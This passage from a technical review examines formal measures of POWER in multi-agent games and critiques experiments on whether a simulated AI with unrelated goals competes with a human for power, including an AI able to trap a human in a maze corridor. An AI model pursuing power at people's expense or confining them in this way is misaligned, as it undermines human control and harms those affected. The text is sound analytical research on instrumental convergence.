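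Adding two players' POWERs also requires a common unit. A single agent's POWER can be in any unit, but the sum depends on how much of one player's reward equals a given amount of the other's. In matching pennies, both players' rewards can be counted in coins, but a person's goals and an AI's have no obvious common unit.

### Two objections from the comments

Readers of the forum version by midco and TurnTrout questioned whether the theorem was worth stating and whether its idea of power made sense. Adam Shimi called the result "pretty obvious", since playing better in a zero-sum game leaves the others less room to get what they want. Turner, who had first guessed that total POWER in a constant-sum game would be the same whatever the players did, replied that the result had not seemed obvious. The appeal was in proving the intuitive conclusion with the same kind of POWER that the single-agent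 theorems use. Shimi then realised that POWER holds everyone else's strategy fixed, a point missed on first reading, and became somewhat more positive.

The proof is elementary, as Shimi said, and the earlier work on equilibria supports that. But the statement Shimi found obvious differs from the theorem and isn't always true. For example, the matcher who switches to heads plays better but also gives the opponent more power.

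Daniel Kokotajlo objected that total POWER is greater the worse everybody plays. This comes close to implying that everybody would be better off playing badly, which can't happen in a zero-sum game. He suggested "useful power", a player's share of the total. Turner replied, without persuading Kokotajlo, that it would be misleading to turn a varying total into a constant one. He said the naive intuition was wrong here because better play leaves fewer mistakes to exploit, so there is less total POWER.

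Shares have another problem, which neither of them raised. In matching pennies the total at equilibrium is 0, so the shares are undefined. Adding a constant to the rewards fixes this, but the shares then depend on an arbitrary constant. In the second row of the first table, the matcher has 64% of the total if winning pays 2 and losing pays 0, but 52% if winning pays 11 and losing pays 9, although the players face the same choices.

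A simpler answer to Kokotajlo's worry is that the sum of the players' POWERs is a poor measure of how well off the group is, because it adds up possibilities that exclude one another. A player's POWER is their expected reward plus whatever they could still gain by switching to a best response while the others stay as they are. When everybody plays worse, the rewards still add up to c and only the missed gains grow. The players couldn't collect all those gains together, because each gain assumes that nobody else switches. For example, when both players show heads nine times in ten, either could expect 0.8 by switching, but they can't both expect 0.8.

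### Seeking POWER takes more than one move

The theorem doesn't show that players seek POWER, and in a one-move game they can't. A player's POWER depends only on the other players' strategies, so the player can't raise it by choosing a different move. In the single-agent theorems, an agent seeks POWER by moving to a state from which it can do well for many goals, but a one-move game has no later state to move to. Stavrianos planned to extend the definition to games played over time.

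A player can, however, reduce the POWER of others, and when two players are opposed, they sometimes have a reason to. The opponent's POWER is c minus the least the matcher could get by playing p. A cautious matcher, who chooses the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff, therefore also leaves the opponent with the least POWER. A player who has spotted a weakness may instead give the opponent more POWER. Against an opponent who favours heads, for example, the matcher earns most by always showing heads, which gives the opponent a POWER of 1. The connection between POWER and guaranteed payoffs is specific to games between two opposed players.

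The definition also leaves out the advantage of committing first. Turner's example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Turner regarded this as a kind of power but considered it outside the project's scope. The omission doesn't matter in two-player constant-sum games, because announcing a strategy in advance can never secure more than the player could already guarantee. Chicken is different because a crash is bad for both drivers, so the game is not constant-sum.

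Stavrianos tried another route to a general result in *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT* (2021). The IMPACT of a player's action is how much the expected outcome changes when somebody who already knows what led to the action learns what it was. Stavrianos proved that, in any game, the variances of all the IMPACTs add up to at most the variance of the outcome. If the outcome is the number of heads among n fair coins, each coin accounts for 1/n of the variance. If there are two or more coins and everybody wins when the number of heads is odd, no single coin has any IMPACT, even though together the coins decide the result. The theorem gives a true upper limit and doesn't require opposed goals. But it limits only the influence players have through their actual behavior, which may be far less than the influence they could have. Stavrianos conjectured a connection with POWER and described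 the idea as far from precise.

The commenter Pattern asked whether gaining POWER comes at others' expense in games that are not constant-sum. Stavrianos answered that this was a conjecture and that only limiting cases had been settled. Pattern was thinking of real life, where a new idea can create options that nobody had before. In a constant-sum game, new options cannot increase the total reward, which stays at c.

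## What happens when goals are partly shared?

Most people who affect one another's options share some goals but not others. Stavrianos and Turner conjectured that power-scarcity is a matter of degree and grows as the players' goals diverge. In the forum version of the first article, midco and TurnTrout describe a spectrum from constant-sum games, where total POWER is fixed in equilibrium, to common-payoff games, where they suspected that total POWER is as large as possible. They hoped that some measure of the correlation between reward functions would cover the games in between.

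### When the goals are identical

The suspicion was that when all players have identical rewards, total POWER equals total best-case POWER. A player's best-case POWER is what they would have if everyone else did whatever suited them. A small coordination game is enough to test this:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both play B, each has a POWER of 2 and the total is 4, which equals the best-case total. Both playing A is also an equilibrium, but then each player can get at most 1 while the other keeps playing A, so the total is 2. In a third equilibrium, each plays A with probability 2/3 and the total is only 4/3. The suspicion is therefore wrong as stated, because in this game it holds only if both players choose the best profile.

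The highest possible total POWER doesn't guarantee a good result. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets 1 if they both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they crash. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they crash. But either could have avoided the crash by switching, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is at its maximum.

In the coordination game, the two players can also gain POWER together, since moving from A to B doubles it for both. But neither has a reason to move first. If Row does, Column's POWER rises from 1 to 2, while Row's stays at 1 and Row's reward drops to 0.

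### Putting a number on agreement

In a second article, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), Stavrianos considered partly shared goals and looked for an "alignment metric", a number for how far the players of any given game are on the same side. The metric should be highest for common-payoff games and lowest for constant-sum games. Adding a constant to a player's utility (the article's word for reward) or multiplying it by a positive number should not change the metric, because neither changes the player's preferences.

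A metric can be global, which means that it depends only on the game, or local, which means that it also depends on the players' strategies. Local metrics are simpler, but they can change when behavior changes and nobody's goals do. Stavrianos tried two candidates on matching pennies and on a version of the prisoner's dilemma with these rewards:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
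| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

One candidate is total utility. In matching pennies it is always 0, and in the prisoner's dilemma it is 2 plus the number of players who cooperate. The other is the covariance of the two players' utilities, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. It is −1 in matching pennies with fair coins and in the prisoner's dilemma if each player defects half the time. But covariance is 0 whenever both players act predictably, so it doesn't reveal the conflict between two players who are certain to defect.

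The article then takes alignment to mean agreement with the welfare of the group, measured by total utility, and compares three totals:

Σ uᵢ(a) ≤ max Σ uᵢ(a) ≤ Σ max uᵢ(a)

The left side is the total the players get from their actual actions, a. The middle is the highest total that any combination of actions would give them. The right side is the total they would get if every player could have their own favourite outcome at the same time. Stavrianos calls the left-hand comparison the Coordination inequality and the right-hand one the Alignment inequality. For two players who both defect, the three totals are 2, 4 and 6. They lose 2 by failing to coordinate, and even their best joint total is 2 less than they would get if each could exploit the other at the same time.

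Stavrianos's metric is the middle total minus the right-hand total. It is never positive, and it is 0 in a common-payoff game because everyone has the same favourite outcome. It is 0 − 2 = −2 in matching pennies and 4 − 6 = −2 in this prisoner's dilemma. Stavrianos attributes the two games having the same value to the arbitrary sizes of the rewards.

That arbitrariness is a serious problem. Multiplying one player's utility by a positive number changes nothing about what either player wants or should do, but it changes the metric:

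| First player's utility multiplied by | Matching pennies | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 1/2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 |
| 10 | −2 | −3 |

If one player's utility is multiplied by a small enough number, the metric rates two opponents in a game of pure conflict as almost perfectly aligned. It therefore fails the stricter form of Stavrianos's second criterion, which would let each player's utility be rescaled separately without changing the result. The Nash bargaining solution, which the article mentions, passes. It is the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over what each could guarantee alone. Rescaling one player's utility multiplies every product by the same factor, so the choice of outcome stays the same. Stavrianos suspected a common principle here but didn't find it.

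The metric is also 0 for any game, such as the stag hunt, in which every player has the same favourite outcome, however much they disagree about the rest. Stavrianos points out that adding one wonderful but implausible outcome, such as a lottery win, can change the result drastically.

### The missing link to POWER

The article ends with a list of open questions, including "how the heck does this all connect back to POWER-scarcity?" Neither Stavrianos nor Turner appears to have published an answer. Two modest connections follow from facts established for the constant-sum theorem, namely that total POWER is never less than total expected reward and that they are equal in equilibrium.

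One connection uses the metric itself. In equilibrium, total POWER can't exceed the highest total reward the game offers. For players with fixed goals, total best-case POWER is the right-hand total in Stavrianos's inequalities. So equilibrium POWER falls short of the best case by at least the size of the metric, which is 2 in the prisoner's dilemma. (The actual shortfall there is 4.)

The other connection is closer to the original conjecture. Suppose the players' rewards always add up to between c and c + δ, whatever their goals and actions. Total POWER is then at least c for every strategy profile, and between c and c + δ in every equilibrium. If one player has g more POWER in one equilibrium than in another, the other players together must have at least g − δ less. With δ = 0 this is the constant-sum result, and as δ grows, the minimum loss to the other players shrinks. This is a graded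 form of power-scarcity, but it depends on how much the total reward can vary, which Stavrianos's metric doesn't measure.

Suppose two friends want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the cinema and the other a concert. If they go to the same place, the friend who prefers it gets a payoff of 2 and the other gets 1. If they go to different places, both get 0.

| Game | Metric | Total reward | Total best-case POWER | Total POWER in equilibrium |
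|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | −2 | always 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −2 | 2 to 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Two friends | −1 | 0 to 3 | 4 | 4/3 or 3 |
| Stag hunt | 0 | 4 to 8 | 8 | 6 or 8 |
| Coordination game | 0 | 0 to 4 | 4 | 4/3, 2 or 4 |

If the friends switch from the cinema to the concert, one gains a unit of POWER and the other loses one, as in a constant-sum game. But in another equilibrium, each usually chooses their own favourite, so they often end up at different venues. Each then has a POWER of 2/3, and both would gain POWER if they always met at the same venue, whichever it was. Whether POWER is scarce therefore depends on which change is being considered, and a single number for the whole game cannot describe it.

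The graded bound is also weak where it would matter most, when two agents' goals are unrelated. Their total reward can then vary a great deal, so δ is large and the bound allows both to gain, though it doesn't imply that they will. Like the constant-sum theorem, the bound also assumes a common unit for the players' rewards.

### Influence over each other's rewards

Stavrianos's IMPACT measure, which tracks how much a player's action changes the expected outcome, can also be applied to partly shared goals. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma defect half the time. Defecting raises a player's own reward by 1 and lowers the other's by 2, so each player has more influence over the other's reward than over their own. Since variance grows with the square of the effect, the other player's choice accounts for four-fifths of the variance in each player's reward.

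This suggests a trade, and *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT* proposes one in which each player adjusts their strategy to benefit the other. In the example, each would give up 1 so that the other gains 2. Stavrianos notes that the players would need some way to coordinate, and that IMPACT concerns variance while players care about average reward, so IMPACT doesn't supply an exchange rate. The article doesn't develop the idea further.

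In equilibrium a player's action has no IMPACT on their own expected reward, because every action they might take is equally good for them. Stavrianos shows that this can also happen outside equilibrium, using rock-paper-scissors with an extra move that always wins. If both players ignore the extra move and randomise over the usual three, their actions have no IMPACT on their own expected rewards, even though each player has the POWER to win at once.

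Stavrianos guessed that IMPACT is roughly a change in POWER, and that limiting one would limit the other. Turner asked in the comments about the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a group's joint result among its members. Stavrianos came to suspect that IMPACT is analogous to the Shapley value, but proved neither connection.

### When people delegate to machines

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a fuller treatment of how shared goals affect results. In a delegation game, each person (the principal) hands all decisions to a machine (the agent), and the agents play against one another. In the paper's opening example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beach road worth 2, and lose 3 or 2 to congestion if they choose the same road. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it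 and congest it. The highest average they could reach is 4, by taking different roads, but it would be 6 if each could have the motorway to itself. The difference of 2 equals Stavrianos's metric for the same game, −4, with the sign reversed and divided by the number of players.

Sourbut and colleagues separate four things that can go wrong, and measure each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
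- Individual capability is how well an agent responds to what the others do, on a scale from its worst response to its best.
- Collective alignment is how closely the players' preferences match the welfare of the whole group.
- Collective capability is how far the agents get from their worst equilibrium towards the highest welfare available.

The paper's main text doesn't use POWER, but it defines individual capability using the same best response that defines POWER in a one-move game. Capability measures how much of that POWER an agent uses. When both players in matching pennies show heads nine times in ten, they have equal POWER, but the matcher's capability is 0.9 and the opponent's is 0.1.

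To compare an agent with its principal, Sourbut and colleagues first put each utility function on a standard scale, which deals with Stavrianos's rescaling problem for that pair. Collective alignment can't avoid the problem entirely, because group welfare depends on how much each player's utility counts. With the scaling they use in their experiments, collective alignment is 0 for matching pennies, 0.05 for the prisoner's dilemma, 0.35 for the stag hunt and 1 for the coordination game. This ranking is more sensible than the one Stavrianos's metric gives, but multiplying one player's utility by 10 in matching pennies raises the figure from 0 to 0.67. Sourbut and colleagues accept this, and require collective measures to stay the same only under changes that preserve the group's preferences.

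Their main theorem limits how far the principals' welfare can fall below the best achievable. The limit is the sum of the losses from agents that don't share their principals' goals, from agents' individual mistakes and from failures to cooperate, plus a remainder. The remainder disappears if the agents' utilities give each principal the same relative weight as the principals' own utilities do. Without this condition, even perfectly aligned and capable agents may reach the wrong compromise. For example, if one car's program scores its passenger's wishes on a scale ten times as large as the other's, the cars will cooperate in that passenger's favour. A separate result limits the gap between the highest achievable welfare and the ideal welfare, in which everyone gets their favourite outcome. This gap can be large only if collective alignment is low.

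There is no such guarantee for the welfare that players actually reach. Sourbut and colleagues prove that collective alignment can be arbitrarily close to 1 while the game's only equilibrium loses almost all the achievable welfare. The traveller's dilemma is an example. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, whoever named the lower one gets 2 extra and the other gets 2 less. Their rewards never differ by more than 4, yet each does best by naming one less than the other whenever the other names more than 2, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. Total POWER there is 4. If both named 100, each could get 101 by naming 99 instead, so total POWER would be 202. Closely shared goals therefore don't ensure that players end up with much POWER, even when each responds perfectly to the other.

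Sourbut and colleagues also tested the measures on randomly generated games. They varied one measure at a time, held the others at 0.9, and generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each for each value they tested. The principals' welfare rose with all four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to coordination being easy in small games. The general pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the theoretical limits became looser. In another 100 random games of various sizes, they found alignment much easier to estimate from observed play than capability, since an observer may never see what a better or worse player would have done. These experiments support the mathematics, but random tables of rewards poorly represent the situations in which people would use such agents.

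### Other ways to measure agreement

Several other papers measure how far players' interests agree, but none gives a bound on POWER. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) measures how selfish players can be and still cooperate. Everyone keeps a share s of their reward and gives the rest to the others, and the "self-interest level" is the largest s at which cooperation is in everybody's interest. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who defects gains s from their own reward but loses 2(1 − s) from their share of the other player's, so the level is 2/3. When s is below 2/3, both players cooperate and total POWER in equilibrium rises from 2 to 4. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to games played over time. With n players, the level can't fall below 1/n, because at s = 1/n everybody is already maximising the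 group's total.

Another approach splits each game into a part where the players' rewards are identical and a part where they cancel out. *Equilibrium Finding in Normal-Form Games Via Greedy Regret Minimization* (2022) uses this split to score games from 0 for pure cooperation to 1 for pure conflict. After 1,000 rounds of a learning method, players in the more adversarial games had more regret, which is how much more they could have earned by sticking to one good action. Regret is roughly the part of a player's POWER that goes unused, so this finding is more closely related to POWER than the other measures are. However, it is about how quickly one family of learning methods learns, and it does not bound how much POWER players have.

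A measure could also ignore the size of rewards and use only incentives, meaning what each player gains by changing their own action. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) describes how to split any game into a "potential" part, where one function tracks every player's incentives, and a "harmonic" part, where some player always has a reason to move away from what another wants. Such a measure would avoid many of the problems with units, but it would leave out the size of rewards, which POWER depends on. The prisoner's dilemma above is purely a potential game, because the number of defectors tracks both players' incentives. It therefore counts as a game of aligned interests, although those incentives lead the players to the outcome with the lowest total reward.

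Players with the same incentives can have opposite effects on each other's POWER. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) identifies a game that can be turned into either a zero-sum game or a common-payoff game without changing its equilibria. The prisoner's dilemma has the same property, because adding an amount to a player's reward that depends only on the other player's action never changes the best response. Some additions produce a common-payoff game in which each player's reward is the total number of defectors. Others produce a zero-sum game in which each player gets 1 for defecting and loses 1 if the other defects. A player gains exactly 1 by defecting in the original game and in both modified versions. But defecting raises the other player's POWER by 1 in the common-payoff version, lowers it by 1 in the zero-sum version,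 and lowers it by 2 in the original.

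## Do a human and an AI with unrelated goals compete for power?

Every result so far has come from games that last one move. The first calculations of POWER for two agents acting over time appeared in October 2022, in a series of forum articles called *Experiments in instrumental convergence*. The series is about whether AIs that learn faster than people will compete with them by default. A simulated human and a simulated AI moved around small grids with unrelated goals, and positions that gave one of them more POWER tended to give the other less. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". (The second name is Simon Suo's user name.)

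At least for agents that look only one step ahead, a simpler explanation than competition is that each agent in the model has strong preferences about where the other one stands, and that the human has no chance to adapt.

### A human who stops learning

The model starts from the expectation that a powerful AI will learn far faster than people do. People learn so much faster than evolution works that nature seems to them to stand still, and Harris and simonsdsuo assume that people will seem just as still to the AI. They calculate POWER in four steps:

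1. They draw two reward functions, R_H for the human and R_A for the AI, from a joint distribution. Depending on the distribution, the two may agree closely or not at all.
2. The human learns π_H, the best policy for R_H, while the AI moves at random. This stands for a world in which nobody has built the AI yet and its parts are just another piece of nature.
3. They freeze π_H. The AI then learns π_A, the best policy for R_A against a human who follows π_H.
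4. They work out the discounted reward that each agent can expect from every state when the human follows π_H and the AI follows π_A.

Averaging over many draws gives each agent's POWER in state s:

POWER_H(s,γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V_H(s) − R_H(s)]

POWER_A(s,γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V_A(s) − R_A(s)]

V_H(s) and V_A(s) are the expected rewards from the fourth step. A state is a pair of positions, one for each agent, and both agents move at the same time. (In the main text of the articles, the human's formula subtracts R_A(s) by mistake. The technical appendix has it right, and the slip makes no difference to the results, because both agents' rewards average 1/2 in every state.)

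The agents "learn" by value iteration, which calculates an optimal policy directly from the rules of the environment. These calculations therefore describe ideal agents and involve no trained AI systems.

Holding the human's policy fixed removes the choice between equilibria that made POWER ambiguous, but it also means the two formulas measure different things. The AI's POWER is the value of a best response, as in Stavrianos's definition. The human's POWER is only what the human gets from a policy that was best in a world without a capable AI, so it leaves out anything the human could gain by noticing the AI and adapting.

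The two definitions can differ by as much as the game allows. In one version of matching pennies with stakes of 1, the human wants the coins to match and gets a tiny bonus for showing heads. Against a random opponent, the human learns to always show heads. The AI then learns to always show tails, so the human's POWER is close to −1 under the frozen-policy definition. Under Stavrianos's definition it is close to 1, because the human could win every time by switching to tails.

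### What happened on the grids

In all the published runs, each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn independently for each state. The reward correlation β measures how closely the two agents' rewards agree. The POWER correlation α measures how closely their POWERs agree across all the states, with every state weighted equally.

The first world is a 3×3 grid. Each agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, and the two can occupy the same cell, so neither can block the other. Each agent can be in any of the nine cells, so there are 81 states.

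If the agents have identical rewards (β = 1), they always receive the same reward, so their POWERs are equal in every state and α = 1. The human's POWER is 0.9206 when the human is in the top-left corner and the AI is in the centre, but 0.9139 when the human is in the centre and the AI is in a corner. The human therefore gains more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own. This is probably because the AI's policy takes the human's behaviour into account, while the human's policy treats the AI as random.

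If the rewards are independent (β = 0), the human still does best in the centre but now has less POWER when the AI has more moves available. The AI's POWER depends on its own position and hardly at all on the human's. Across the 81 states, α is about −0.5.

Harris and simonsdsuo then moved to a maze of 31 cells, with independent rewards throughout. They varied how far ahead the agents looked and whether the agents could share a cell. The POWER correlations were:

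| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four values are negative. The ban on sharing a cell makes short-sighted agents less opposed and far-sighted agents more opposed.

Two positions from the short-sighted runs help to explain the first row. In the first, the AI stands in a corridor next to the human. In the second, the human is in the same place but the AI is at a junction elsewhere, where it has more moves. When the agents can share a cell, the human has a POWER of 0.680 in the first position and 0.653 in the second, because the AI has fewer moves in the first. When they can't share a cell, the figures are 0.640 and 0.651, because the neighbouring AI blocks one of the human's moves, and this lowers the human's POWER more than the AI's lack of options raises it. The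 AI also has less POWER when the human is next to it. Both agents therefore have less POWER in the same states, which raises α towards zero.

Far-sighted agents have more to gain from blocking each other. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right, and an agent at the corridor's entrance can trap the other inside. The AI's POWER is highest when the human is in one of two cells inside the corridor and the AI is two steps from being able to trap it there. The human's POWER is much lower in those two cells than elsewhere.

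Harris and simonsdsuo were surprised to see signs of this appear fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9. Some dependence on γ makes sense, since an AI that guards the corridor gives up its own freedom immediately and benefits over a long time. A reward 20 steps away keeps 12% of its weight at γ = 0.9 and 82% at γ = 0.99. It is less clear why the change should be abrupt, and they recommend looking for similar jumps in other environments.

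The AI does not necessarily use its option to trap the human. A reader of the first article in the series brought up a buyer who publicly commits to paying no more than $5,000 for a used car. The commitment leaves the buyer with fewer options but a stronger bargaining position. Harris replied that the corridor is similar, because the AI can trap the human only by staying in one spot itself. The AI's POWER is higher when it is free to go and block the corridor than when it is already blocking it. Being able to trap the human is valuable for a wide range of goals, but actually doing so helps with only some of them.

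It is odd that an AI with unrelated goals gains anything when the human is trapped. This may be partly because a trapped human can't get in its way. The way the model assigns rewards is probably a larger reason, and it also explains much of why α is negative.

### Where the negative correlation comes from

The effect is easiest to follow when γ is close to 0, so that only the next step counts and POWER is the average reward in the next state. Suppose each agent is either at a dead end, with one possible next cell, or at a fork, with two. The agents can't obstruct each other, and every pair of next cells is a separate state with its own random reward for each agent.

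When both are at forks, the four possible next states form a table in which the human chooses the row and the AI chooses the column. The human expects the AI to move at random, so it picks the row with the higher average. The AI knows which row this will be and picks the column it prefers, so it gets the better of two rewards, or 2/3 on average. The AI chooses by its own rewards, which are unrelated to the human's, so the human gets, on average, the mean of the row it chose. The better of two such means averages 37/60, or about 0.62, as it did for Row when Column tossed a coin.

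If the AI is at a dead end, the human simply takes the better of two rewards and averages 2/3. The four situations compare as follows:

| Human's moves | AI's moves | Human's POWER, independent rewards | AI's POWER, independent rewards | Both agents' POWER, identical rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

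With independent rewards, α is −0.17. As in the grids, the AI's POWER depends only on its own moves, and the human's POWER falls when the AI gains a move.

The same calculation comes close to the published numbers. On the 3×3 grid, an agent has three moves from a corner, four from an edge cell and five from the centre, which gives an α of about −0.6 when only the next step counts. For a human with four moves, the calculation gives a POWER of about 0.67 when the AI has three moves and 0.65 when it has four. The published values for the human's POWER in the maze, at γ = 0.1, are 0.680 with the AI in the corridor and 0.653 with the AI at the junction.

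The human and the AI do not compete for power in this small world. When both agents are at forks, the human averages 0.62 whether the AI pursues its own goal perfectly or moves at random, so the AI's skill does the human no harm. The AI does harm the human by being able to end up in either of two places, which makes the human's own rewards harder to predict, but a weather system with two possible states would do the same harm.

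A human who could adapt would avoid even that loss. If it knew which column the AI would choose, it could take the better of the two rewards in that column and average 2/3, just as it does when the AI is at a dead end. Under Stavrianos's definition, the human's POWER in these four situations depends only on the human's moves, and the AI's POWER depends only on the AI's moves, so α is exactly 0. The negative correlation comes entirely from holding the human's policy fixed. This argument works only when nothing after the next step matters. Over a longer horizon, the AI's route also affects which states the human can reach later, and it is unclear how much of the −0.32 in the far-sighted runs would remain if the human could adapt.

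The way the model assigns rewards also matters. Harris and simonsdsuo explain in a footnote that each agent's reward depends on the positions of both. When the AI moves one cell, the human faces a completely different set of rewards for the cells it can move to, as if they had been redrawn at random. The agents' goals are unrelated in the statistical sense, since knowing what one wants reveals nothing about what the other wants, but each agent cares as much about the other's position as about its own.

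Suppose instead that an agent's reward depends only on its own cell, and that the agents still can't block each other. The AI then has no effect on the human at all. The human's best policy is the one it would follow alone, and its POWER is some function f(h) of its own cell h. The AI's POWER is the same function of its own cell, f(a). Over all the states, every human position occurs with every AI position equally often. The average of the product f(h)·f(a) is therefore the product of the two averages, so the covariance is zero and

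α = 0

exactly, for any maze and any discount factor. (The only exception is a world where every cell gives the same POWER, in which case α is undefined.) It doesn't even matter whether the two agents like the same cells. Two people who both love the window seat are not rivals if the seat can hold both of them.

Excluding states in which the agents share a cell changes the result slightly. A cell with high POWER is then never paired with itself, which gives α = −1/(N−1) for N cells, or about −0.03 in the maze. This is small compared with the differences in the table of maze results.

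Blocking would affect agents that care only about their own cells, but it can raise α if they are short-sighted. In a circular corridor where every cell is alike, an agent has three moves, or two if the other agent is right beside it. Ignoring cases where both want the same empty cell, each agent has a POWER of 3/4 when they are apart and 2/3 when they are neighbours, so their POWERs rise and fall together even though their goals are unrelated.

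One argument for the original choice is that the single-agent theorems also attach a reward to every state, and a state describes the whole world, including anyone else in it. An AI with a random goal about the arrangement of all matter would care where people are, because people are made of matter. The experiments are a fair model of agents whose goals are about everything, but a poor model of an AI that wants to prove theorems or run a warehouse and is indifferent to most of what people do elsewhere. Such an AI would compete with people only because of blocking, scarce resources or interference with its work, and the experiments don't separate these causes from the effect of the rewards.

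### How much agreement is enough?

If independent goals give a negative α and identical goals give α = 1, some intermediate level of agreement should bring α to zero. On the 3×3 grid, this happened at a reward correlation of about β = 0.2. Harris and Suo took this to mean that the human must make a real effort to align the AI's goals with the human's before the two stop competing for power.

To get an intermediate β, they mixed the two extreme cases. With probability β, the AI receives exactly the human's reward function, and otherwise it receives an independent one. POWER is an average over draws, so in every state each agent's POWER is a weighted average of its values in the two extreme cases:

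POWER_β = β · POWER₁ + (1−β) · POWER₀

Turner pointed out this relation, which means that the threshold depends on how strongly POWER varies from state to state in each case. That variation differs between environments. In the small world of forks and dead ends, mixing rewards in this way brings α to zero at a β of only about 0.09.

The threshold also depends on the choice to mix in this way. For example, a correlation of 0.46 also arises if the human's reward in every state is the AI's reward plus 0.1, with 1 subtracted from any total above 1. An AI reward of 0.5 then goes with a human reward of 0.6, but an AI reward of 0.95 goes with a human reward of 0.05. The two agree about most states, but the states the AI values most are the ones the human values least. Each agent's rewards, taken alone, are still uniform between 0 and 1.

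Now let the human have only one move, while the AI chooses its favourite among several next states, and count only the next step:

| AI's moves | AI's POWER | Human's POWER, mixed rewards | Human's POWER, wrapped rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

β is 0.46 in both human columns, but over these four situations α is 1 with the mixed rewards and −0.55 with the wrapped ones. With the wrapped rewards, the states in the AI's top tenth are the human's worst, and the AI is more likely to find one of them when it has more options.

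Harris and Suo acknowledge this weakness in a footnote. They describe an AI whose highest rewards coincide with the human's lowest, and conclude that a correlation coefficient is not a useful measure of alignment for any real application. The figure of 0.2 describes one grid and one way of mixing rewards, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate of how well aligned an AI needs to be. An optimising AI pursues the outcomes it ranks highest, so agreement about those outcomes matters most.

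### From POWER to competition

According to the articles, agents with a negative α will, on average, compete with each other. The articles also say that short-sighted agents who both have less POWER when they are neighbours "collaborate" to avoid each other. These claims are about behaviour, but α only compares how valuable states are to the two agents, whether or not either agent would go to those states or try to keep the other away from them.

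Thorstad points out that discussions of instrumental convergence often show that power would help agents with a wide range of goals, then assume that such agents will pursue it. Measurements of POWER on a grid are evidence only about whether power would help. The AI in the maze has more POWER when it could trap the human, but the published figures don't show how often it does.

In reply to a question about an AI that wants only to make paperclips, Harris suggests recording an agent's POWER in every state it passes through on the way to its goal. Harris expects POWER to rise as the agent moves towards a well-placed junction and to fall as it commits to a destination. A pure maximiser would end with no POWER, having given up every option to reach its goal. Recording the human's POWER as well, in a setting with two agents, would show whether the AI's pursuit of its own goal takes POWER from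 the human in practice.

A positive α doesn't rule out conflict either. Harris and Suo give the example of two friends playing the video game Minecraft, who benefit from each other's buildings but can't both mine the same block of gold. Their POWERs may be positively correlated over the game as a whole even though they compete for the gold. A single correlation over all states doesn't show such conflicts or how much is at stake. α can be the same whether the human loses 0.001 of POWER or all of it whenever the AI gains some.

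The strongest claims came in the publicity. In *New Research*, a podcast summary, Jeremie Harris presented the work as the first experimental demonstration of power-seeking in AI and added that preventing competition may require extreme precision in the design of AI systems. (Jeremie Harris hosts the podcast and co-founded the company where Edouard Harris did the research.) Neither claim fits the experiments well. They calculate the value of positions for ideal agents, and on the 3×3 grid a reward correlation of 0.2, which is far from extreme precision, was enough to remove the opposition.

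In their articles, Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as existence proofs and say that their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples. They ran hundreds of experiments and reported a handful. They believe that misalignment by default is fairly robust, but say that they could be wrong and that this would be good news.

They also mention two choices that might have affected the numbers. One is the uniform distribution of rewards. Real rewards are often sparser, with a few outcomes worth far more than the rest. The other is the seed policy, their term for how the AI behaves while the human is learning. They always used random moves, and early tests suggested that this choice affects the results fairly strongly. A human who learns beside an AI with a fixed routine tends to be easier to exploit afterwards than one who learns beside a randomly moving AI. This makes sense, because a human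 who has relied on a routine has no reason to prepare for anything else.

Readers raised further limits in the comments, and Harris and Suo mostly agreed with them. One reader imagined two agents that want to build the same house but can't see into each other's minds. Each might reason that the house will turn out wrong unless it is there to finish the job, and so protect itself and gather resources. The two could end up fighting even though they want the same thing. The reply was that the model is of little use here because neither of its agents is uncertain about the other in this way. The AI knows the human's policy perfectly, and the human never considers that there might be an AI.

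In the model, identical rewards guarantee α = 1, but this only means that a state that is good for one agent is equally good for the other. The agents may not know that they share a goal. If they wrongly suspect each other, they could waste much of what they both want, and α would still be 1 because they would lose equally.

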